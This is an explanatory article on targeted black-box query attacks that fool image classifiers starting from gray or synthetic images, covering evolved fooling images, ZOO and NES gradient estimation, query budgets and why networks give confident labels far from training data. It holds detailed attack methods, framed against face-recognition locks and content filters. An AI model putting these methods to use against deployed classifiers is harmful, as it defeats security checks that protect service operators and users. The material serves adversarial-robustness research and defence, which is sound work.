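# Targeted query attacks on image classifiers that start from a blank or synthetic image

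## Fooling an image classifier with queries alone

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as goldfish, laptop or stingray. Many classifiers run behind a web service or inside a device, where an outsider can submit pictures and read the answers but cannot inspect the program. A targeted query attack uses those answers to find a picture that the classifier assigns to a class the attacker chose in advance. Most of these attacks slightly alter an ordinary photograph. A smaller group starts from a blank canvas or a synthetic pattern, which the attacker keeps changing until the classifier returns the chosen class.

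The central example is Region Attack, which starts from a uniform gray image. Du, Fang and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018). They call an attack "input-free" if the attacker can choose any starting image and the final image need not stay close to it. The practical questions are how many images the attacker has to send and when the search fails.

### What the classifier returns

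To the classifier a picture is a list of numbers. Inception V3, a network that many of the experiments attack, takes 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, so 268,203 numbers, which attackers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. From these the network computes one number per class, the logit, which can be any size and either sign. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1. With Z(x) for the logits of an image x and F(x) for the scores, the score of class i is

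F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

and the label C(x) is the class with the largest score. Three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0 get scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits changes none of the scores, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. People read the top score as the classifier's confidence, and for ordinary photographs that is often a fair reading. But a high score means only that one class is far ahead of the others. It is no guarantee that the picture contains anything.

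Nearly all the experiments use classifiers trained on ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition associated with it, which began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions. The relevant version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools and places. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that it contains over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. ImageNet's makers collected pictures from the web and paid online workers to confirm that each showed the named object.

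More than a tenth of the classes are dog breeds, "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, and sunglasses appear twice. An attack that targets "laptop" but produces "notebook" counts as a failure, although few people could explain the difference. There is no class for "nothing here", so a classifier with only these outputs must give even a blank image one of the 1,000 labels.

### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

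An adversarial example, in the usual narrow sense, is a correctly classified picture with a small change that makes the classifier get it wrong. The idea is older than modern image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to work on spam filters in 2004 and dates the first gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a wider definition that includes any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Only this wider definition covers pictures built from nothing.

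Images built from scratch to fool a classifier have a separate name, "fooling images". In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) use the term for unrecognizable images that a classifier still assigns to a class with high confidence, and they consider this failure in some respects worse than an ordinary adversarial example. An ordinary adversarial example alters a picture that contained an object, while a fooling image may contain almost nothing at any point in the attack.

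An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. If the goal is to have a cat classified as a dog, for example, the label "toaster" is a failure. Untargeted attacks make little sense for a blank image because it has no correct label to move away from. This is one reason nearly all work on attacks that start from a blank image is about targeted attacks.

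Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can use them to compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise a chosen score fastest. A black-box attacker can only send images and see the classifier's answers. Each image and its answer make up one query. A black-box attacker who wants a gradient has to estimate it from the scores of many slightly different images, which takes most of the queries.

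### Three levels of access

How much an attacker can learn from one query depends on what the service sends back. The names vary from author to author, but there are three levels:

- Score-based access (all class scores): the attacker learns whether a small change helped or hurt the target class, even while that class is far from winning.
- Partial-information access (only the top few scores): the attacker learns the same thing, but only while the target class is on the list.
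- Label-only access (only the winning label): the attacker learns whether the target has won yet, and nothing about how close it is.

Most commercial services offer the second level of access. Google's Cloud Vision service, for instance, chooses among tens of thousands of labels and returns scores for only a handful. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found only one designed for this level, which surprised them because such access is so common. Du and colleagues had described another in 2018. The survey's example of label-only access is a face-recognition tool that answers "match" or "mismatch".

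*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives some idea of how much harder targeted attacks become when the classifier returns less information. It reports attacks on Inception V3 at all three levels of information, with the same small limit on how much each photograph could be changed. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. Success rates fell from 99.2% to 93.6% to 90%, the last on a smaller sample of 100 images.

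These figures show how particular algorithms perform, not how useful the information is in principle. When Suya and colleagues gave attackers the top label and its score, an attack that ignored the score did better than the two attacks that used it for most of the range up to 100,000 queries.

The query budget is the largest number of queries the attacker may make in one attack. Services impose one through rate limits and prices, and an attacker may also stop early to avoid notice. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of at least $2.40 per thousand queries, after the first 2,500, for one commercial image filter. At that rate, their three median query counts would cost roughly $28, $120 and $6,500. Budgets in experiments range from 2,000 queries to a million. Suya and colleagues offer only one realistic case of unlimited queries, in which the model runs on the attacker's own machine with its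 weights sealed inside protected hardware.

### The problem with a photograph and without one

The usual targeted problem starts from a photograph x that the classifier labels y. The attacker picks a different class y′ and looks for a change d, one number per pixel value, such that

C(x + d) = y′ and ‖d‖ < c.

The second condition is the perturbation bound. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which combines changes over the whole image. Ilyas and colleagues used an L∞ bound of 0.05, so no colour value could change by more than a twentieth of its range, or about 13 steps out of 255.

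The first condition is awkward to search on, since it is simply false until the moment it becomes true. With scores available, attackers replace it with something that changes gradually. One such objective, which Du and colleagues give in their account of the problem, is

f(x, y′) = max{ max over t ≠ y′ of log F(x)ₜ − log F(x)ᵧ′ , −κ }.

This is the highest log score among the other classes minus the target class's log score. It is positive while another class scores higher than the target, and zero when they tie. The constant κ sets the margin beyond which increasing the target's lead brings no further benefit. An attacker can also ignore the other classes and just raise the target's score.

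Without a natural starting image, the formal problem is only to find an image x, with all its values between 0 and 1, such that C(x) = y′. Gupta and colleagues also want the target's score to be as high as possible, and to reach it by changing few pixels of an empty canvas. This difference matters when comparing results, because a classifier can report the target class with very little confidence. With 1,000 classes, a label can in principle win with a score just above 0.1% if the other 999 share the rest evenly.

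The second version differs from the first in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, it drops the bound on how far the image may change, so the attacker can push any pixel all the way to black or white and doesn't need to keep checking how far the image has drifted. Second, it starts from a gray image, which contains no object. In the first version, an attack that starts from a photograph of a dog and aims at "stingray" has to overcome the evidence for "dog" while the bound forbids painting the dog out.

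The gray image is not quite neutral, so some targets start closer than others. Du and colleagues report that Inception V3 ranked "whistle" fifth for their gray image, with a score of 1.21%, about twelve times what each class would get if all scored equally. The two changes can also be made separately. Du and colleagues tried starting from a gray image with a bound on how far it could be altered, and from a photograph of rocks with no bound.

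Without the bound, any image is allowed, so an attacker who wants the answer "goldfish" can send a photograph of a goldfish. The problem is hard only for an attacker who has no picture that the model already classifies as the target. Anyone can get a picture of a goldfish, so experiments on ImageNet stand in for cases where the attacker cannot photograph or download an example of the target class.

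Lacking an image that the classifier already assigns to the target class is the greatest handicap at the two lower levels of access. The partial-information attack of Ilyas and colleagues starts from an image of the target class, so the target appears in the list of returned classes from the first query. Suya and colleagues note that label-only attacks usually need such an image as well. If an attacker starts from a gray square, the classifier may not return the target class at all, which leaves the attacker no score to increase.

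### Where the setting is realistic

The motivating case in Du and colleagues is a face-recognition lock, where the attacker may have no picture of any face that opens it. Gilmer and colleagues give a similar example, a thief with a stolen phone. They sort attacks by what the attacker may submit, from inputs that must be indistinguishable from a given starting image to inputs with no constraint at all. The stolen phone is at the unconstrained end because nobody is there to notice a strange input. They also looked for a real product where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change and could not find a compelling one, which is decent support for dropping the bound.

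Blank starts don't work in other cases from the same paper. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past the copyright filter while still showing the match. A spammer's image has to carry the advertisement. At a checkpoint with face recognition and guards, the attacker can choose any disguise that looks like a real person, which rules out gray static. An attack that ends in visible noise is useless wherever a human has to see an ordinary picture, even if it takes few queries.

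Even the face lock fits this setting less well than it seems to. A lock only accepts or rejects, so the attacker has label-only access, while the main experiments on Region Attack give the attacker all 1,000 scores. The phone that Gilmer and colleagues describe also takes depth readings of a physical face, so the attacker would have to turn the image into a physical object. A thief who knows whose phone it is may well find the owner's photograph online too, so the attack would no longer have to start without an accepted example.

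Evidence suggests that real attackers use cruder methods. NIST reports more than 80,000 attempts to fool one identity-verification service in the second half of 2020, by people wearing masks or using deepfakes or other people's pictures. It also cites a study of a commercial phishing detector in which attackers cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimization. Apart from any malicious use, blank-start attacks show what a classifier responds to when an image contains no object, which is closer to how Gupta and colleagues treat them.

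### Counting successes and queries

Two numbers summarize most experiments. The success rate is the share of attacks that reach the target label within the query budget. The other number is the average number of queries per attack, though researchers differ on which attacks they include. Du and colleagues start every attack from the same gray image and target each of the 1,000 classes in turn, so their success rate is the number of classes reached divided by 1,000. Their average includes only successful attacks.

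Averaging query counts over successful runs alone can make an attack that often fails look more efficient than it is. Suppose two attacks each try 100 targets with a budget of 10,000 queries per target. Attack A reaches the 40 easiest targets in 1,000 queries each and fails on the other 60 after using the full budget. Attack B also reaches those 40 in 1,000 queries each, and it reaches the other 60 in 6,000 each. A's average is 1,000 queries and B's is 4,000, even though B reaches every target.

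| | Success rate | Average over successes | Average with failures counted at 10,000 | Total queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 40% | 1,000 | 6,400 | 16,000 |
| Attack B | 100% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

B needs the same number of queries as A on every target A can reach, and it also reaches the rest. B's first average is four times A's only because it includes the hard targets.

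The same reversal occurs in real data. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) compares its method with an earlier one, Bandits, in untargeted attacks limited to 2,000 queries per image. On one ImageNet classifier, Bandits averaged 409 queries per successful attack and the new method averaged 427. But Bandits succeeded on 84.9% of images, compared with 96.6% for the new method. When each failure is counted as 2,000 queries, Bandits averages 648 and the new method 481.

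Counting failed attacks as using the full query budget is an imperfect fix, because the average then depends on where the experimenter chose to stop. A failed attack would have needed at least that many queries and might never have succeeded. The choice of budget can affect the median even more. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which counts failures as 10,000 queries, points out that the median is 10,000 once fewer than half the attacks succeed. A curve of success rate against queries used is the most informative way to report results. When every attack succeeds, as with Region Attack on Inception V3, the averages with and without failures are the same.

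*Back in Black* (2021) groups published success rates by the conditions behind them, including whether the attack had to finish within a fixed number of queries. It lists a reported 92.2% for one attack and 100% for another on the same kind of network, but those two rates alone are not enough to determine which attack is stronger.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tests only photographs that the classifier already labels correctly, so that existing mistakes do not count as successes. Similarly, an attack that starts from a gray image gets a success without changing the image when the target is the class the classifier already assigns to it. This can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the success rate across 1,000 different target classes.

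A larger concern is that classes can share queries. An answer with all 1,000 scores gives information about every class, so an attack that targets all the classes together can divide its query total among them. Gupta and colleagues calculate 2,000 queries per class for one older method by dividing its two million queries (400 images in each of 5,000 rounds) by the 1,000 classes. An attacker who wants only one of those classes might need more than 2,000.

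## 2014 to 2015: Evolved images that look like nothing and are classified with confidence

The older method in that calculation comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images from random starting points and coined the term "fooling images". They wanted to compare what a network responds to with what a person sees, not to attack a system. They had hoped that images with very high scores would also look like the objects, but most looked like coloured static or abstract patterns.

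The experiments used two networks, AlexNet and LeNet. AlexNet learned the ImageNet classes from 1.3 million photographs, and the copy used here mislabels 42.6% of new ones. LeNet learned to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 gray images of 28 by 28 pixels, and mislabels 0.94% of new digits.

### One champion per class

The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, is a general tool for finding many good solutions at once. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the example of an engineer who wants the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. The program divides heights and weights into a grid and keeps the fastest robot found so far in each cell. Nguyen and colleagues used classes instead of cells. Their archive for ImageNet has 1,000 places, and each holds the image with the highest score so far for one class. After filling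 the archive with random images, the program repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the stored images at random.
2. Copy it and change the copy at random (a mutation).
3. Send the copy to the classifier and read the scores for all the classes.
4. Compare the copy with the champion of every class, and replace each champion that it beats.

A mutated copy of the champion for "baseball" may score worse as a baseball but better as a ping-pong ball than any earlier image. It then becomes the ping-pong champion, and later mutations start from it. Mouret and Clune say that such switches between goals can help a joint search, and they cite an experiment in which a joint search found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. Nguyen and colleagues mention, without showing the data, that evolving images for one class at a time did not change their results. If so, the joint search saves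 queries mainly because each of the classifier's answers is used for every class.

### Pixels or a formula for pixels

Nguyen and colleagues ran this search with two encodings, meaning two ways of storing an image so that the program can mutate it.

The direct encoding stores every pixel separately. For ImageNet, each of the 256 by 256 pixels has three numbers (hue, saturation and brightness), which makes 196,608 in all. Every number starts at a random value between 0 and 255, so the first images are static. A mutation initially changes each number with probability 0.1, and this probability halves every 1,000 generations (batches of new images). A new image therefore differs from its parent in nearly 20,000 numbers at the start, but in only about 20 after 10,000 generations. After 15,000 generations, the average number of changes is below one, so many new images would be exact copies of their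 parents. If the program followed this schedule to the end, the last quarter of a 20,000-generation run can't have added much.

The indirect encoding instead stores a small formula, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's coordinates, x and y, and returns a colour. Running it at every coordinate produces the whole image. A CPPN has units and weighted connections like any neural network, but its units can compute different functions, here sine, sigmoid, Gaussian and linear. For example, a unit that computes sin(40y) produces horizontal stripes, and a Gaussian of x makes the left half of the image mirror the right. Changing the 40 to 50 moves every stripe at once, whereas the direct encoding would need thousands of coordinated mutations. Each CPPN starts with no hidden units and gains them over time, so the search covers simple patterns before complicated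 ones.

CPPNs can also produce recognizable images. On the website Picbreeder, people evolved CPPN images by picking the ones they liked as parents, then named the results. AlexNet's top label for these images was often related to the name. So the encoding alone does not explain why a search with CPPNs produces unrecognizable patterns when it does.

### How confident the networks were

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median score for the target class |
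|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

With the direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to evolve an image for each digit that LeNet classified with over 99.99% confidence. None of these images looked like handwriting. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet had overfitted its small training set, so they moved on to ImageNet.

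There, static did much worse. Its median confidence was 21.59%, though that may be enough to make the target class the top label. For 45 classes, confidence still reached 99% or more. CPPN images did far better with a quarter as many generations, and many scored above 99.99%. When Gupta and colleagues re-ran both searches in 2025, they got similar medians of 25.89% for static and 90.81% for CPPN images.

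For comparison, the median top score on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs was 60.3%. It was 86.7% on photographs that the network labelled correctly and 33.7% on those it got wrong. A typical CPPN image therefore scored about as high as a correctly classified photograph. The comparison somewhat favours the evolved images, because each is the best result of a long search, while the photographs were not selected for their scores. Still, a confidence threshold high enough to reject most of these patterns would also reject many correctly classified photographs.

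With white-box access, Nguyen and colleagues also produced such images without evolutionary search. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient of the target class's score until AlexNet assigned 99.99% confidence to mostly unrecognizable images. So the effect does not require starting from full static either.

The CPPN search did worst on classes 157 to 286, which are mostly dogs and cats. One explanation Nguyen and colleagues suggest is that ImageNet has so many pictures of dogs and cats that the network may devote more units to them and overfit them less, which would make it harder to fool. If so, larger training sets would be a partial remedy.

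They also suggest that the dog breeds compete with one another for score. A vaguely doglike pattern raises the logits of many breeds together, but the softmax makes all the classes share a total of 100%. Ten breeds with equal logits can get at most 10% each, however far they are ahead of everything else. Nearly the same pattern became champion for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. If this competition is the cause, adding classes would lower the scores of fooling images, but it would be a weak defence because the combined score for dogs would still be high. Both causes may contribute, and the experiments do not separate them. Adding up the scores of all the dog breeds would be a fair test, because competition between breeds predicts a high total.

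Many images also fooled networks they had not evolved against. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the evolved images, though both gave that label a score of 99% or more for only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on about a fifth of the images. When the search used the average score of three networks, it still found images scoring above 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 generations. The transfer between networks suggests that the images contain something the networks learned in common, along with details specific to one network.

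### Fragments of objects, often repeated

Someone who knows the label can often see what the image has in common with the class. The "baseball" image has red stitching on white, "starfish" has orange on the blue of water, and "remote control" has a grid of buttons. A pattern only has to contain what sets its class apart from the other 999 classes, and the search doesn't reward including the rest of the object.

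Researchers disagree about how unrecognizable such images are. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 48 of the CPPN images to 200 people and asked them to choose between the machine's label and a random one. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, people matched eight images of static to class names and did better than chance on each image.

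But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalyses this agreement and finds it weak and highly variable. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. In new experiments that controlled for these factors, agreement dropped to near chance. The two results can be reconciled, because an orange blob can resemble a bagel more than a pinwheel without anyone taking it for a bagel, and the network may also be using colour.

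Many of the CPPN images repeat the same motif. The encoding alone could explain this, since a sine unit produces repetition whether or not it raises the score. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the edited images through the network again. In many cases the score dropped slightly. They concluded that the extra copies had added to the network's confidence, and that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of an object. A network that had learned how many ears a fox has should give a lower score to an image with dozens of them.

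This is early but fairly thin evidence that repetition helps. Nguyen and colleagues show examples but give no count, and they don't compare the drop with the effect of removing something that wasn't repeated. Four years later, Region Attack made repetition part of the search by copying one small patch across the whole image.

### Retraining with a class for fooling images

To add the missing "nothing here" class, Nguyen and colleagues collected CPPN images that had fooled a network and added them to the training data under a new label. They then trained a new network and ran the evolution again.

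Retraining with an extra class for fooling images failed on digits. The class started with 6,000 fooling images and gained another 1,000 in each later round. By the fifteenth and last network, it held about a quarter of all training images. The median score of newly evolved images fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it recovered each time and was 99.15% for the last.

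On ImageNet, one round of retraining lowered the median from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the retrained network was as accurate as before on ordinary photographs. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are themselves simple strokes on a plain background. They had put 9,000 images into the fooling class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, and retraining did not prevent fooling without that imbalance.

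The new network had apparently learned to recognize the style of CPPNs. It put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images into the fooling class, though people had bred those images to be recognizable and none had been in its training data. This is a good reason to doubt that the same network would resist static or a pattern grown from a gray square, but the experiment tested neither. The median score of 11.7% also doesn't measure how many target classes were still the network's top prediction.

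### Why a meaningless image can get a high score

Part of the explanation is that the classifier must give every image one of 1,000 labels. This divides the space of all possible images into 1,000 regions, and real photographs of goldfish fill only a tiny part of the goldfish region.

A classifier that must pick a label could still give every class 0.1%, so the forced choice does not explain the high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the confidence comes from what a discriminative model learns. Such a model estimates p(y | x), the probability of each label y given the image x, and is trained only to separate the classes. An image far from any class boundary can therefore score very high without being near a real example. A generative model would also estimate p(x), the probability of the image itself, and could discount a confident label on an image that almost never occurs.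 This remained a hypothesis because generative models of the time could not handle ImageNet.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributes these errors to linearity and the large number of inputs. If a logit is a weighted sum of pixel values, many tiny changes in the right direction add up. In a hypothetical model with 196,608 inputs and an average weight magnitude of 0.01, moving every input by 0.01 in the direction that helps raises the logit by about 20, enough to exceed nearly any other class's logit. The argument does not depend on the network being deep, and the experiments support this. Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, made errors on 59.8% of "rubbish" inputs, with an average confidence of 70.8% in those mistakes.

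### A theorem about images far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved part of this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU is the function max(0, t), which many networks apply at every hidden unit. A network made of ReLUs, weighted sums and the usual pooling steps is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

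Now take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the input crosses only finitely many borders and finally stays in one region for good. From then on the logit of class k is

Z(αx)ₖ = α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ

where vₖ holds the weights for class k in that region, ⟨vₖ, x⟩ is the weighted sum, and aₖ is the constant. The class with the largest weighted sum pulls away from the others at a steady rate, and the softmax turns a growing lead into a score that approaches 1. If there is one rival, the constants are equal and the lead is 0.1 per unit of α, the winner's score is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100.

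The theorem requires that no region give two classes identical weights, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely to fail in a normally trained network. It also requires that α be free to grow without limit, and it holds only for almost every x.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that images can't be scaled up without limit. Pixel values stop at 1, and a mid-gray image becomes pure white at α = 2, so the theorem does not directly apply to any image an attacker could submit. Scaling can still work in practice. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the result to the range from 0 to 1. Ordinary networks remained more than 95% confident in 98.7% of cases on MNIST and in at least 99.8% on three other sets of small images. On one of these, CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was 8.1, which pushes about seven-eighths of the values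 in uniform noise to the maximum. The network was therefore confidently labelling an almost white image with scattered darker specks.

The theorem is also limited for targeted attacks, because it guarantees a high score only for whichever class has the largest weighted sum in the direction of x. It doesn't show that every class has the largest sum in some direction, or how to find a direction that favours "stingray". Some classifiers avoid this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose logits shrink with distance from the training examples, give nearly equal scores to all classes once an input is far enough away.

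### The price in queries

Nguyen and colleagues never used AlexNet's weights in the evolutionary runs, so these were already black-box attacks with score-based access. They also mentioned the danger that someone might fool a security camera by showing it static in place of a face. But the search relies heavily on a full list of scores. If the classifier returned only the top few, the program could update only the best image for each of those classes.

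The experiments were not designed to save queries. According to the instructions for *Fooling Code*, the software used to run them, an ImageNet run of 5,000 generations took about four days on 128 processor cores, while a digit run took around five minutes on an ordinary four-core machine. Gupta and colleagues counted 8,000 queries per class for the run with direct pixels, four times as many as for the CPPN run. Nguyen and colleagues also averaged AlexNet's scores over ten crops of each image, so an attacker who had to submit the crops separately would need ten times as many queries.

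The program needs this many queries largely because it uses little of the information in each answer. It discards any mutated image that does not beat a champion, even though a mutation that lowers the score is informative, because the opposite change might well have raised it.

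## 2017 to 2018: Estimating gradients from a classifier's scores

Gradient estimation uses the drops in score that the evolutionary search discarded. The size of each rise or fall shows how much a pixel affects the score, and measuring it for every pixel gives an approximate gradient without access to the network's weights.

In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this idea to build an attack. The name stands for zeroth-order optimization, which uses only a function's values, not its derivatives. Until then, black-box attackers mostly trained a substitute network to imitate the target, then used white-box methods to create images that fooled the substitute and might also fool the target. In tests on CIFAR-10, that approach succeeded in at most 11.5% of targeted attacks, while ZOO succeeded in 96.8%. Chen and colleagues trained their substitute from only 150 initial images, so a better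 one might have narrowed the gap.

### ZOO: one pixel value at a time

To measure the effect of pixel value number i, ZOO sends two images, one with the value raised by a small amount h and one with it lowered by h. If f is the objective the attacker wants to reduce, the estimated slope is

gᵢ = [f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001.

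Estimating the full gradient one pixel value at a time takes two queries per value, or 536,406 queries for Inception V3's 268,203 values. At 20 milliseconds per image, a single step would take about three hours, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of steps.

ZOO therefore estimates only part of the gradient in each iteration. It picks 128 values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries and updates only those. It also searches over a smaller image, for example 32 by 32 pixels, and smoothly enlarges the result before adding it to the photograph. This leaves 3,072 numbers to choose instead of 268,203. If progress stalls, the attack moves to a finer grid and concentrates on regions where it has already made large changes.

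The objective f is the log-score difference from the first section, plus a penalty for moving away from the original photograph. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential because a trained network often gives nearly all the score to one class. On a log scale, raising the target from 0.0006% to 0.0012% counts as much as raising it from 30% to 60%. This matters for any attack that starts with the target class scoring far below the top class. Detecting such small changes requires precise scores, because a service that rounded them to two decimals would return zero for both 0.0006% and 0.0012%.

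For untargeted attacks on Inception V3, Chen and colleagues allowed 1,500 iterations, or about 384,000 queries, and succeeded on 88.9% of 150 photographs. They reported only one targeted attack on this network, which they deliberately made hard. The goal was to have a photograph of a bagel classified as a "grand piano", a class that began with a score of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after roughly 3.9 million queries. By then the score for "bagel" had fallen from 97% to about 0.6%, and the score for "grand piano" was slightly higher. Without the gradual move from coarse to fine grids, the attack did not succeed within the 20,000 iterations allowed.

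*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) reported a fuller test of targeted attacks, running ZOO on 50 ImageNet photographs with random target classes. ZOO succeeded on 38 of them (76%), and the first success on each took a mean of 2,226,405 queries. If each of the 12 failures is counted as the full 5.12 million queries that 20,000 iterations allow, the mean across all 50 rises to about 2.9 million.

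### Averaging over noisy copies

Ilyas and colleagues changed all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), sends the classifier copies of the image with random noise added and uses the scores to estimate how to change the image. Despite its name, NES has little in common with the evolutionary search of 2014, since it keeps no archive of champions and uses low scores as well as high ones. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) describes it as essentially gradient estimation with random vectors.

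Let s(x) be the target class's score for image x. NES replaces it with the average score of noisy copies,

J(x) = E[s(x + σu)],

where u is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one per pixel value, and σ sets the size of the noise. E stands for the average over all possible noise. If σ is small, J is nearly the same as s, but an attacker can estimate its gradient from scores alone.

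To see why, write θ = x + σu for a noisy copy and π(θ | x) for its probability density. The average is then an integral, and x appears only in the density:

∇J(x) = ∫ s(θ) ∇π(θ | x) dθ

The attacker can't estimate this directly by sampling, because ∇π is not a probability density. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this turns the integral back into an average over noisy copies:

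∇J(x) = ∫ s(θ) π(θ | x) ∇log π(θ | x) dθ = E[s(θ) ∇log π(θ | x)]

This is the log-likelihood step. It leaves the classifier's score outside the derivative, so the attacker only has to differentiate the noise distribution, which is known. For Gaussian noise, log π is −‖θ − x‖² / 2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to x is (θ − x) / σ², which equals u / σ. The result is

∇J(x) = (1/σ) E[s(x + σu) u].

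The attacker multiplies each noise pattern by the score it produced and averages the results, so patterns that produced high scores count for more.

In practice this average is erratic, because every score contains a large part that has nothing to do with the noise. Ilyas and colleagues remove most of that part by using each noise pattern twice, once added and once subtracted. With n patterns u₁ to uₙ, the estimate is

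ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ [s(x + σuᵢ) − s(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

and costs 2n queries. Each term measures the slope along one random direction, just as ZOO measures it along one pixel value. A cheaper variant compares every noisy copy with the score of the unchanged image, which needs only n + 1 queries. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) describes both variants and finds that the choice of noise distribution matters little.

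### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has just two pixel values, a and b, and the target's score is 0.2 + 0.3a − 0.1b. The true gradient is (0.3, −0.1), but the attacker doesn't know the formula. The current image is (0.5, 0.5), with a score of 0.30. The noise size is 0.1 and the two directions are (1, −1) and (1, 1), which requires four queries:

| Direction | Image with noise added | Score | Image with noise subtracted | Score | Difference |
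|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.34 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.32 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.28 | 0.04 |

With n = 2 and σ = 0.1, the divisor 2nσ is 0.4, so

ĝ = [0.08 × (1, −1) + 0.04 × (1, 1)] / 0.4 = (0.12, −0.04) / 0.4 = (0.3, −0.1).

This equals the true gradient. Without the subtracted copies, the same two directions would give [0.34 × (1, −1) + 0.32 × (1, 1)] / 0.2 = (3.3, −0.1). The first number is eleven times its true value because the base score of 0.30 has not cancelled.

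The estimate is exact here because the score is linear and the two directions are at right angles and cover both dimensions. With the direction (1, 1) alone, the estimate would be (0.2, 0.2), which has the wrong sign for b. ZOO would also need four queries for two pixel values, so NES saves none in this example. It saves queries on large images because the attacker can use far fewer directions than there are pixel values.

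### Signed steps inside a bound

Once they have an estimate, Ilyas and colleagues use only its signs. Every pixel value moves by the same amount η, up if its estimated slope is positive and down if it is negative. They then clip the result, meaning that they pull back any value that has moved too far from the original photograph x₀:

x ← clip(x + η sign(ĝ), x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε)

Each value must also stay between 0 and 1. In the example, a step of 0.01 moves the image to (0.51, 0.49) and raises the score from 0.300 to 0.304. If the bound ε is 0.05, further steps in the same direction stop at (0.55, 0.45), where the score is 0.32.

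The attack can ignore the sizes of the slopes because an L∞ bound limits each value separately. Although a matters three times as much as b, moving b doesn't reduce how far a can move. For a linear score, the best image within the bound has every value at one of its limits, and the sign of its slope determines which one. Using only the signs also makes the length of the estimate irrelevant, which helps because that length is badly wrong in high dimensions.

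### Why 268,203 dimensions make the estimate noisy

The ImageNet attacks used 50 noisy images per estimate, made by adding and subtracting each of 25 random directions. Each pair of images gives the slope along one direction. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) treats each such measurement as one linear equation about the gradient. The gradient has 268,203 unknown components, so 25 equations leave it almost completely undetermined.

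With n random directions in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the NES estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(n/d). For 25 directions and 268,203 dimensions, that is about 0.01, which puts the estimate almost at right angles to the gradient, at 89.4 degrees. The estimate is also roughly a hundred times too long. If the gradient is spread fairly evenly over the pixels, about 50.3% of the estimate's signs are right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

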